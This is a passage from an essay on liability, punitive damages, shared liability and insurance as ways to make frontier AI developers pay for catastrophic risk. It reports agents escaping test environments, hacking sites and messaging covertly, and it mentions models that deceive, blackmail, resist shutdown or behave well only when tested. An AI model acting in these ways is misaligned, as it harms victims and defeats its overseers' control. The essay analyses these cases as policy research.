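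Such a company also has less reason to buy insurance. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. About 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that this person could never have paid.

### Harms after which nobody can sue

Some harms would go uncompensated even if the company responsible had unlimited wealth, because no court could order it to pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil gives the examples of human extinction and a disaster so disruptive that the legal system stops working. He calls such harms "practically non-compensable", and he includes in that category harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

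A developer could not pay damages for a million deaths. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule, which makes a million deaths a $10 trillion loss. Courts usually award somewhat less for a death, partly because, as Weil points out, damages leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Even so, the total would be far more than enough to bankrupt a developer.

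After an irreversible catastrophe, a court may have no later conduct to correct, so the prospect of damages would have to prevent the catastrophe in advance. But a developer has no damages to fear from an event that no plaintiff survives. Its managers would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to take care, although, as Weil says, their deaths would be a much smaller loss than everyone's.

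Courts would still function after some irreversible harms. If an attacker used a model to make a virus that then became permanently established in the population, victims could sue for years. The developer might pay them everything it had, but the money would not remove the virus.

### What developers could pay in 2026

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A year earlier, Weil had put the figure at about $10 billion. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. For comparison, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital they keep for losses larger than expected.

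Cristian Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, then considered which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment without insurance. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had few physical assets but might be able to raise the money from investors. He thought xAI was safer than most start-ups because it had a supercomputer and the support of the world's richest man.

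Anthropic has far more money than it did when Trout put its value at about $60 billion and its revenue at about $2 billion a year. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). In November it proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

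A $20 billion judgment would therefore take about 15% of Anthropic's cash. The $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in *Bartz* was about 1%.

A catastrophe could still cost far more than Anthropic has. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion (Friedman 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*). Anthropic's cash would just about cover Katrina's damage, but less than 1% of the pandemic's cost to the United States.

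Victims would also have to share that cash with other creditors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. The company expects to pay for this out of future revenue, which a catastrophe could wipe out. In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually rank equally with the company's suppliers. If victims were owed $1 trillion, suppliers claimed $200 billion for broken contracts and the company had $131 billion left, each creditor would receive about 11 cents on the dollar.

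On the other hand, Trout criticises Shavell's model for ignoring future profits, which the owners of a bankrupt company lose as well as its cash. If those profits are counted, the richest developers are much less judgment-proof than their cash alone would suggest. Alphabet's shares were worth trillions of dollars in 2025, so its owners would have had good reason to fear even a $1 trillion judgment.

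Trout's earlier work treated judgment-proofness as the main problem, but he later concluded that other problems matter more. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because both care more about winning the race to build the most powerful AI.

That is a reasonable guess about two people, but it isn't evidence of how companies respond to liability. Trout also chose $20 billion because he wanted to know what insurers could fix. Anthropic's new wealth supports his argument for harms of that size, but most developers still couldn't pay for a harm fifty times larger, and the incentive is weakest for harms they can't pay for.

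### Weil's plan for punitive damages

Weil would have courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a harm small enough for the developer to pay for, and the same conduct also risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the part of that risk that exceeds what anyone could collect from the developer after a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion releases a model that will probably cause ten incidents of $10 million each. The release also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm, of which $950 billion would be uncollectable. The expected uncollectable harm is $95 million, so the court in each of the ten cases adds $9.5 million to the damages.

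| Chance of the $1 trillion harm | Expected uncollectable harm | Punitive damages per incident | Ratio to compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $95 million | $9.5 million | 0.95 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $950 million | $95 million | 9.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | $9.5 billion | $950 million | 95 to 1 |

The last row has the same 1% risk as the earlier example, in which the developer refused to spend $1 billion to halve it. Under Weil's plan, the precaution would also cut the punitive damages by $4.75 billion, from $9.5 billion to $4.75 billion. With the $0.25 billion the developer already expected to save, its total saving would be $5 billion, exactly what the precaution is worth to society, so it would now spend the $1 billion.

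These figures treat all ten incidents alike. Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, where a plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected uncollectable harm. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is all the payable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The elasticity *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected with the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity for all the payable harms. Plaintiffs whose injuries are more closely connected with the catastrophe receive more.

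In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and deceives people into taking part, and a hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, Weil would add $2 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation, a ratio of 200 to 1. In his view, the developer was lucky, because it could not have known that the system would reveal its dishonesty in such a limited way.

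### Whether small harms come first

The plan collects nothing if the catastrophe is the first thing to go wrong. Events in 2026 are somewhat reassuring on this point, at least for AI agents that break out of their test environments. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, about 700 agents escaped at OpenAI in July and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki to exchange messages, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into an Australian government health portal. These incidents had identifiable victims and killed nobody. They resemble one of the near misses Weil imagined two years earlier, in which a system defrauds people online or takes over its server before anyone shuts it down.

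Other dangers may come without such warnings. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A system hiding its aims would have good reason to avoid small crimes. Terrorists who used a model to design a virus might cause no harm until they released it.

Weil replies that some badly behaved systems will be too short-sighted to wait, and others will act too early and fail. He also says that if a developer thinks an incident it could pay for is likely enough to happen before a catastrophe, it will try hard to avoid both, even if nobody has been hurt. But he accepts that the law needs some other tool if a developer can be confident there will be no such incident.

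Awards must also be enormous if warnings are rare. In the earlier example, a 1% risk carried $9.5 billion of expected uncollectable harm. If there were only a 1-in-20 chance of a single payable incident, the award for that incident would have to be $190 billion to make up for the 19 times in 20 when the developer paid nothing. A company with $50 billion could not pay that, so the plan would not solve the problem of liability exceeding what a developer can pay.

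### If developers prevent only the warnings

A developer might respond to the plan by preventing the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a spending limit on a payment agent would prevent many thefts but would not stop another user from getting help with a weapon. Better containment of agents is more promising because it should prevent both minor and major break-ins.

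Weil's reply depends on his formula. Suppose a cheap filter cuts the ten $10 million incidents to five but does not change the 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe. If punitive damages were a fixed multiple of compensation, the filter would halve them. Under the formula, the five remaining victims would share the same $95 million in punitive damages, each receiving $19 million instead of $9.5 million. The developer would save $50 million in compensation, as it should, but nothing in punitive damages.

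This approach fails if a developer prevents every incident it could pay for, because nobody is then left to sue. Weil acknowledges this, and told Filan that he worries about developers eliminating those incidents without solving the larger problem. The approach would also fail if developers made those incidents so rare that the award in each exceeded their assets.

The formula also rewards a developer for reducing the risk of catastrophe even if the number of small incidents stays the same, because *N* falls. Whether a jury can tell that *N* has fallen therefore matters much more than whether the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm.

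### What a jury would have to estimate

Weil suggests that expert witnesses could estimate *N* from tests of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of following it and the chance that it would do so if it could. Suppose they estimate a 10% chance that the model could carry out an attack causing $1 trillion in harm, and a 1% chance that it would if it could. That route has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and adds $1 billion to the expected harm. The sum across routes would be a minimum, since experts will not think of every route.

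The jury would have to estimate the risk from what the developer knew or should have known when it released the model. That would be hard for jurors who had just heard how the model failed. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), about three-quarters of the people who judged a city's decision in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify a precaution. Most of those who knew that a flood had happened said the city was negligent not to take the precaution.

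Experts would also disagree. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of them put it at 25% or more. Those estimates cover AI as a whole. Estimates for one release could easily vary by a factor of a hundred, which in the table above is the difference between $9.5 million and $950 million per incident.

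Weil thinks his plan can work even if juries are quite inaccurate. A developer responds to the award it expects, so awards that are too high and too low cancel out as long as juries don't lean in one direction. He adds that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, but earlier and with less information. The comparison is fair, though regulators, unlike juries, can revise their answer after a year.

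Random errors in jury awards do not average out when some awards are more than a developer can pay. If juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $190 billion, the average award is $100 billion. But a developer with $50 billion would pay either $10 billion or $50 billion, an average of $30 billion. Random errors therefore reduce the developer's incentive to prevent harm, even if juries are unbiased.

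Trout raised a related objection in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He expects the courts' estimates to vary so much that a developer might decide its money was better spent on a good legal team than on making its model safer. The plan would also give developers more reason not to test their models, because their own test results would be some of the best evidence of the risk.

### Malice and *State Farm*

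American courts would have to change the law on punitive damages to adopt the plan, starting with the requirement of malice or recklessness. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, regardless of malice. Courts have not adopted their approach, and Weil told AXRP that he does not expect courts to adopt his either.

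A plaintiff might try to prove recklessness with a developer's own warnings. The Register, which Tsai quotes, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warns of models that blackmail people, resist being shut down or create "existential risks". A lawyer could argue that the company knew of the danger and released its models anyway. Anthropic would point to its tests and safeguards, and a jury would probably find it hard to call a company reckless when it had taken the risk seriously. The malice requirement would then exempt careful developers, even though their models may still risk causing harm that nobody can pay for.

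The Constitution is a further obstacle because it limits punitive damages. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned a car insurer that had refused to settle a claim against one of its customers. A jury awarded the customer and his wife $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut these to $1 million and $25 million, but the Utah Supreme Court restored the $145 million. The US Supreme Court overturned that punitive award and said that few awards would satisfy due process if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was above single digits. Under Weil's plan, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe gives a ratio of 9.5 to 1, at the edge of that guideline, and a 1-in-100 chance gives 95 to 1. The guideline would therefore obstruct the plan most for the riskiest models, where the extra damages are most needed.

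Punitive damages can exceed the single-digit guide. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a fraudulent claim to oil and gas rights that had cost the victim only $19,000, partly because the scheme could have done much more damage. This helps Weil's plan, which also depends on harm that could have happened.

A later case is a bigger problem for him. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. A participant in the clinical trial could perhaps claim for the risk to their own life, but that risk accounts for a tiny share of the $2 billion.

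Weil would rather have legislatures make the change. They could drop the malice requirement and announce the rule in advance, which would address the complaint that developers had no warning, but they could not override the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution.

### Charging in advance, or charging someone else

Trout's 2024 proposal would avoid juries by charging developers a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each disaster is. To encourage honest answers, the government would pay experts more for giving an answer that proved more common than the experts had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

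The fee can be charged without waiting for a small accident, and it covers extinction and any other harm the experts can imagine. Trout accepts that it is in effect a tax on risk. Weil objects to taxing AI risk because nobody can measure it in advance. That objection is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary harms, because his punitive damages would also require a jury to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

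Shavell's 1986 paper considers several other remedies, including a minimum asset requirement. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a rule can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant with $100,000 of expected losses might cause several million dollars of damage in a bad accident. Its owner could be willing to pay the $100,000 and still fail a $2 million asset test. A $1 trillion test would close most of the AI industry. Compulsory insurance would add only about $20 billion to what victims could collect, if Trout's estimate is right.

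Shavell also suggests making other parties liable, such as a company's owners. This works best if they have money and can control what the company does. Liability would give Anthropic's strategic business partners a reason to press for safety, but they would have little formal power to insist on it because they mostly hold non-voting shares.

If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, Friedman would make the other frontier developers liable for the rest. He takes the idea from the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which the government could estimate from the developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue.

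In the precaution example, the plan would give rivals a reason to help pay. Suppose there are five developers with $50 billion each. The one considering the $1 billion precaution still saves only $0.25 billion, because it loses everything in a catastrophe with or without the plan. But each of its four rivals now saves $0.25 billion too, so together the five save $1.25 billion, which is more than the precaution costs. If each of the five paid $200 million, all of them would be better off.

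Friedman hopes that developers would make agreements of this kind, monitor one another and share safety tools. They would need to trust each other with a lot of confidential information, and he suggests an antitrust exemption to make clear that they may cooperate. Each would also be tempted to let the others pay, but a deal is at least possible because there are only a handful of companies.

The usual worry about shared liability is that a developer will take less care if its rivals pay for its accidents. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals would pay only after the developer had used up its own money. He would consider exceptions, such as when a developer is close to an important safety discovery, and might then make it repay its rivals over time. He adds that the public already bears the cost when a developer cannot pay, and that rivals are better placed than the public to object.

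His formula for the shares is cruder than the idea behind it, because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size more than its care. A large, cautious company could therefore owe more than a small, reckless one. That would give the large company a reason to watch the small one closely, or to lobby for rules that drive it out of the market.

Unlike Weil's punitive damages, shared liability requires no warning incidents and no estimate of a catastrophe that never happened, but the money may disappear when victims need it. Guaranty associations can usually rely on healthy insurers to pay for a failed one, whereas an AI catastrophe could frighten customers and investors away from every developer at once. Even if all five companies stayed solvent, the victims of a $1 trillion harm would collect at most $250 billion. They would also need a working court to order the payment,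 so shared liability gives developers no additional reason to prevent a catastrophe that no court would survive.

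## How an insurer can change the conduct of the company it insures

A developer can ignore the risk of a catastrophe it could never pay for, but if it buys insurance, it pays a premium for its risks every year, whether or not there has been an accident. The insurer also has a reason to ask how the developer works, because it will have to pay if something goes wrong. How much the insurer can find out, and how hard it can push the developer to change, depends on how it sells, prices and renews the policy.

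### Underwriting step by step

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, the law professors Baker and Swedloff (2013) identify seven ways liability insurers influence their customers, from pricing to lobbying for safety rules. Most are a routine part of selling a policy. Suppose a developer wants cover for an agent that makes payments from users' bank accounts.

| Step | Information the insurer uses | Pressure on the developer |
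|---|---|---|
| Application and inspection | A questionnaire, past incidents, test results, perhaps its own attempts to trick the agent | The developer has to look for weaknesses in order to describe them |
| Risk model | Losses at similar companies, or engineers' analysis of how the agent could fail | None directly, but the model determines which safeguards earn a discount |
| Price | The expected cost of claims | A safeguard that lowers expected claims lowers the premium |
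| Deductible and limit | How large a loss each side could bear | The developer still pays the first part of each loss and anything above the limit |
| Conditions of cover | Evidence about which safeguards work | The developer must, say, make users approve large payments |
| Monitoring | Logs, scans and incident reports during the year | The developer has to fix new faults or risk losing cover |
| Refusal | Everything learned so far | The developer bears the whole risk and may lose customers |
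| Claims handling | The cause of each loss | The insurer may refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms |
| Renewal | The year's claims and any changes to the agent | The price and conditions change |

An insurer can influence a company by refusing to cover it only if the company needs insurance. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and OpenAI and others soon made similar promises. Smaller companies have bought insurance so that they can make such promises too, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. One of these companies can lose sales if an insurer turns it down. A company with as much cash as Anthropic can manage without an insurer much more easily.

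As Baker and Swedloff explain, a typical liability policy also lets the insurer run the defence and settle without the customer's consent, although policies for large organisations are an exception. If a family sues a start-up over its chatbot, the start-up's insurer may therefore decide whether the case produces a precedent.

Policies usually last a year, so an insurer can respond to an accident within twelve months. By comparison, the *Garcia* lawsuit took 22 months to settle and *Benavides* took more than six years to reach a verdict. The insurer can also raise a developer's premium after an accident at another company. But a developer that releases two main models a year will have changed its product twice before the insurer reviews the policy, unless the policy requires it to report each new model.

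Insurance can also reduce the effect of slow courts. In the running example, an uninsured developer skips the $20 million precaution if damages are six years away, because the $30 million saving is then worth only about $13 million to it. An insurer that earns 4% a year on its money would have to set aside about $24 million today to cover the same $30 million. If the insurer cuts the premium by that much in return for the precaution, the developer saves more than the precaution costs.

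That calculation assumes that the insurer foresees the claims when it sets the price, but the insurer may not foresee them. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, led to huge lawsuits decades later, when insurers could no longer change the price of the old policies.

### Why insurance needs liability behind it

An insurer bases its premium on what it expects to pay out, which may be much less than the harm its customer causes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, criticise the suggestion that insurance alone could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause others. A company that never expects to pay damages has no reason to insure against them. Forcing it to buy a policy would not solve the problem, because the premium would reflect only the few harms that led to payment.

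If only a tenth of harms lead to payment, a precaution that costs $20 million and prevents $30 million of harm saves the insurer $3 million. Even a perfectly informed insurer would not offer a large enough discount to justify the precaution. Liability insurance therefore fails to deter the same harms that lawsuits fail to deter, including password thefts that nobody traces to an AI model and catastrophes after which nobody could sue.

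### Moral hazard

Moral hazard, the drop in care once an insurer bears the loss, can completely remove the incentive to take precautions. Suppose a developer buys full cover for the $1 billion harm in the running example, and the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the $20 million precaution. The premium is the same either way, so taking the precaution saves the developer nothing.

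Insurers can respond by tying the premium to the customer's care, or by leaving part of the loss with the customer. Let *D* be the deductible, the part of a loss the developer pays before the insurer pays anything. Let *s* be the share of the fall in expected claims that the insurer passes on as a discount. The precaution lowers the chance of harm by three percentage points, so it saves the developer

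0.03 × [*D* + *s*($1 billion − *D*)]

| Share passed on as a discount | Deductible | Developer's saving | Does the $20 million precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | No |
| None | $100 million | $3 million | No |
| Half | None | $15 million | No |
| Half | $400 million | $21 million | Yes |
| All | None | $30 million | Yes |

A rich developer could pay a $400 million deductible, but a start-up with only $50 million could not. Insurers therefore have to influence smaller companies almost entirely through the price and conditions of cover.

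Charging everyone the same price also attracts riskier customers, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose half the developers take the precaution and have $20 million of expected harm each, while the rest have $50 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each of them $35 million. A careful developer then pays $55 million for the precaution and the policy. If it can bear the risk itself, it can drop the policy and pay $40 million on average for the precaution and any harm. If the careful developers leave, the insurer collects $35 million from each remaining customer but expects to pay out $50 million.

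Trout cites studies in which insurers failed to control moral hazard. One found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Others found that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued.

### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the care its customers stop taking. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect. If a company already takes the right amount of care, the most an insurer can do is restore what moral hazard removed. It can improve on the situation without insurance only if something else is already making the company careless, and Trout finds several candidates:

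- the company could not pay for all the harm it might cause
- rivals can copy its safety research, so it bears the full cost and gets only part of the benefit
- an accident at one company could damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power
- a struggling company worries more about running out of money than about a lawsuit
- managers expect the government to step in after a disaster
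- founders are overconfident and pay too little attention to rare events
- managers expect to have left before a rare accident happens

An insurer that covers most of an industry can profit from safety research that no single company would pay for. Similarly, a fire insurer that covers a whole street gains more from a fireproof house than the house's owner does, because the neighboring houses are safer too. Insurers can do less about a race to release models first. Trout says that if premiums only match expected claims, each company still faces the same choice between speed and safety. An insurer would also have to require a minimum safety standard.

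Whether insurers make the effort depends on four conditions, the first of which is the type of policyholder. A large company can supply good information and is worth inspecting individually. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

An insurer's influence also depends on the type of risk. Trout thinks insurers can do most about rare, severe accidents that hurt third parties, because customers punish a company less readily for those than for a bad product. Insurers have more trouble with unsettled law, criminals who adapt and risks that change quickly. Kidnap insurance may even encourage kidnapping, because kidnappers know that someone can pay the ransom.

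Trout's third condition is the type of insurer. Specialist insurers know their industry better, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record of preventing losses. A mutual's members have a direct interest in one another's safety because they share the cost of accidents.

The last condition is the structure of the insurance market. When many insurers compete, one that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival offering a lower price, whereas a dominant insurer keeps more of the benefit. Under a negligence rule, however, insurers may resist a new safeguard, because once it becomes common practice, courts may treat customers without it as careless.

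Frontier AI meets these conditions only partly. There are few developers, they are large, and the worst risks fall on strangers, but the technology changes every few months and the law is unsettled. No specialised insurer or mutual covers most of the industry. Trout does not expect one to form on its own, so he wants the government to intervene.

### What happened in cyber insurance

The US government once hoped that insurers would make computer systems safer. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which protections worked, give discounts to customers who used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than any regulator could.

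Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to improve security, and they expect the same of AI insurance.

Part of the problem was that insurers lacked data. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but seldom had to report other cyberattacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Insurers did not expect the sharp rise in 2019 and 2020 in claims over ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers then doubled or tripled many premiums.

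Insurers also struggled to judge a customer's security. They relied on long questionnaires, which can miss important details. A company might say in good faith that it requires a second proof of identity at login when it has forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security saved little.

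In cyber insurance, competition often weakened insurers' motive to reduce risk. Brokers and customers wanted quick, unobtrusive assessments, and Schwarcz and Wolff say many insurers kept using questionnaires because they did not want to upset their clients. By contrast, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue have argued that competition gives insurers a motive to reduce risk that government regulators lack, according to a review in Jotwell.

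The insurers' own lawyers were an unexpected obstacle. After a breach, a lawyer usually takes charge of the response and hires the technical investigators, so that the company can argue that the findings are confidential. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people involved in this work, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client, and increasingly told them not to write a final report.

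Insurers almost never received written findings. Lawyers briefed them by phone instead, and one underwriter compared the result to "a game of telephone". After heavy losses in 2020, the same underwriter had rebuilt a ransomware model from personal understanding, "not from real data". A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them take photographs.

Insurers accepted this partly because they would also have to pay for any lawsuit, in which a frank report could help the plaintiff. Some also feared losing business if they asked for more. To keep down the cost of claims, insurers weakened their own ability to monitor the companies they insured. By the time of the interviews, one insurer had drafted a policy that required customers to hand over investigators' reports, but it was not yet pushing customers to accept it.

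AI could make all of this harder. If nobody traces an attack to an AI model, it won't appear in anyone's claims data as an AI loss. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist.

The comparison is stronger for the thousands of businesses that use AI than for the handful that develop frontier models. An insurer can't afford to send engineers to every small company with a chatbot, but it could send them to a developer that pays millions of dollars in premiums. The insurer would still face the conflict over written evidence, since a developer expecting lawsuits has good reason to let its lawyers run an investigation.

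### Where insurers have raised safety

Older examples are more encouraging. The fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build with brick. When electricity caused new fires, insurers paid for Underwriters' Laboratories to test and certify equipment. In 1959 car insurers set up a research institute that later rated how well cars protected people in a crash, and insurers lobbied for airbags. American traffic deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, according to Trout and colleagues, though better roads, seat belts and medicine also account for much of the decline.

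Some studies isolate the effect of insurance better. In one that Trout cites, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks became over 20% less common after Michigan replaced a state cleanup fund with private insurance. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, whereas the state fund had not. These results suggest that discounts can reduce risk when an insurer can measure it, but the safety of an AI model is much harder to check than the age and design of a fuel tank.

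Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He has a commercial interest in the question because he works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards and risk models for AI insurance, although he says he did the research before he joined.

He first argues that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they broadly agree on certain requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. This counters the claim that insurers can never find lasting safeguards. But the improvement took about two decades, and insurers of frontier AI developers may not have that long.

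Trout also argues that even crude premiums help. A premium that rises with revenue makes it more expensive to deploy a risky product widely, even if it doesn't depend on the company's precautions. In the terms of Shavell's model, it discourages activity but doesn't encourage care. The benefit is therefore limited, because a careful developer would pay for its safeguards and still be charged as much as a careless rival with the same revenue.

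Cyber insurance has been profitable, but an insurer can make money from careless customers if it charges them enough on average. Insurers measure profitability by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, and usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 the ratio for American cyber insurance was 32.4%, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers worldwide about $3 billion. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) puts the American cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion and predicts that AI insurance will grow in a similar way, which may well be right.

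Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers can sometimes save more by spending on lawyers than on safety. He proposes disclosure rules and clearer liability, and cites workers' compensation as an example. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then had little to gain from arguing over fault, and they sent inspectors and engineers into factories. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though machinery was also improving, so the insurers' work doesn't explain the whole decline.

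The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger evidence about how ordinary insurers behave when they compete for customers. Trout's best examples involve mutuals, shared research institutes or clear rules on who pays, and frontier AI has none of these yet.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, which doesn't work for a rare catastrophe. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, an insurer covering all five would wait about twenty years on average for its first claim. The insurer has to model causes instead, by estimating how an accident could happen, how likely each step is and how much damage would follow, as insurers already do for hurricanes.

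Nuclear power is Trout's best example. American nuclear insurers formed a joint company in the 1950s, with government support, because no single insurer would take the risk. The company employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and adjusts the premium according to what they find. Its ratings roughly match those of the government regulator.

The nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident per 400 years of operating a reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. For a hundred reactors, that would mean an accident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual incidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

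This success is less impressive than it looks. A premium includes a margin for profit and uncertainty, so an insurer can charge as if accidents were common without believing that they are. The 1981 study also came two years after the Three Mile Island accident, which may have influenced the premiums. The insurers also protected themselves by capping each policy, and the cap has hardly risen since 1957, adjusted for inflation.

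Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Insurers have since built models of terrorist attacks, and underwriters consider these models very uncertain but better than nothing.

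Life insurers coped fairly well with Covid-19. They had long included epidemics in their models, partly because European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income, however, had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts sometimes disagreed.

Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophic risks reasonably well once they have recognised them, but badly before then. AI catastrophes should therefore be easier to price than terrorism was in 2001, since developers themselves warn investors about catastrophic accidents. But Abraham and Sharkey note that ordinary liability policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning them, which is close to how insurers treated terrorism before that year's attacks.

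Even a catastrophe that insurers recognise can be very expensive to cover if it hits many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will rarely pay more than $200 million. If all the customers instead rely on one AI model with a 1% chance of failing for everyone at once, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million, but it needs about $10 billion available in case the model fails. If investors want 8% a year on that money, holding it costs roughly $800 million a year, eight times the expected claims. Most of the premium would then pay for capital, so a safeguard that halved the chance of failure would barely reduce the premium. Many insurers would rather exclude the risk. Even for a single company, they could probably cover no more than about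 $20 billion.

Trout points out that AI models have one advantage over nuclear reactors. An insurer can cheaply attack a model to see how it fails, but it can't melt down a reactor as a test. However, a reactor runs for decades with much the same design, so each inspection adds to what the insurer knows, whereas a test of an AI model may be out of date within months. A model could also pass a test by behaving well only when it detects one. An insurer would need to inspect every major release and have the right to suspend cover until its engineers had finished.

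## What insurers cover and exclude in AI in 2026

Frontier developers are few and rich, and they negotiate their own insurance policies, but they want more cover than any insurer will sell them. The many businesses that use their models mostly buy standard policies, often with wording written before ChatGPT. In 2026 insurers began to exclude AI from those standard policies, while a few specialists offered to cover it separately in small amounts.

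### Verisk's optional exclusions

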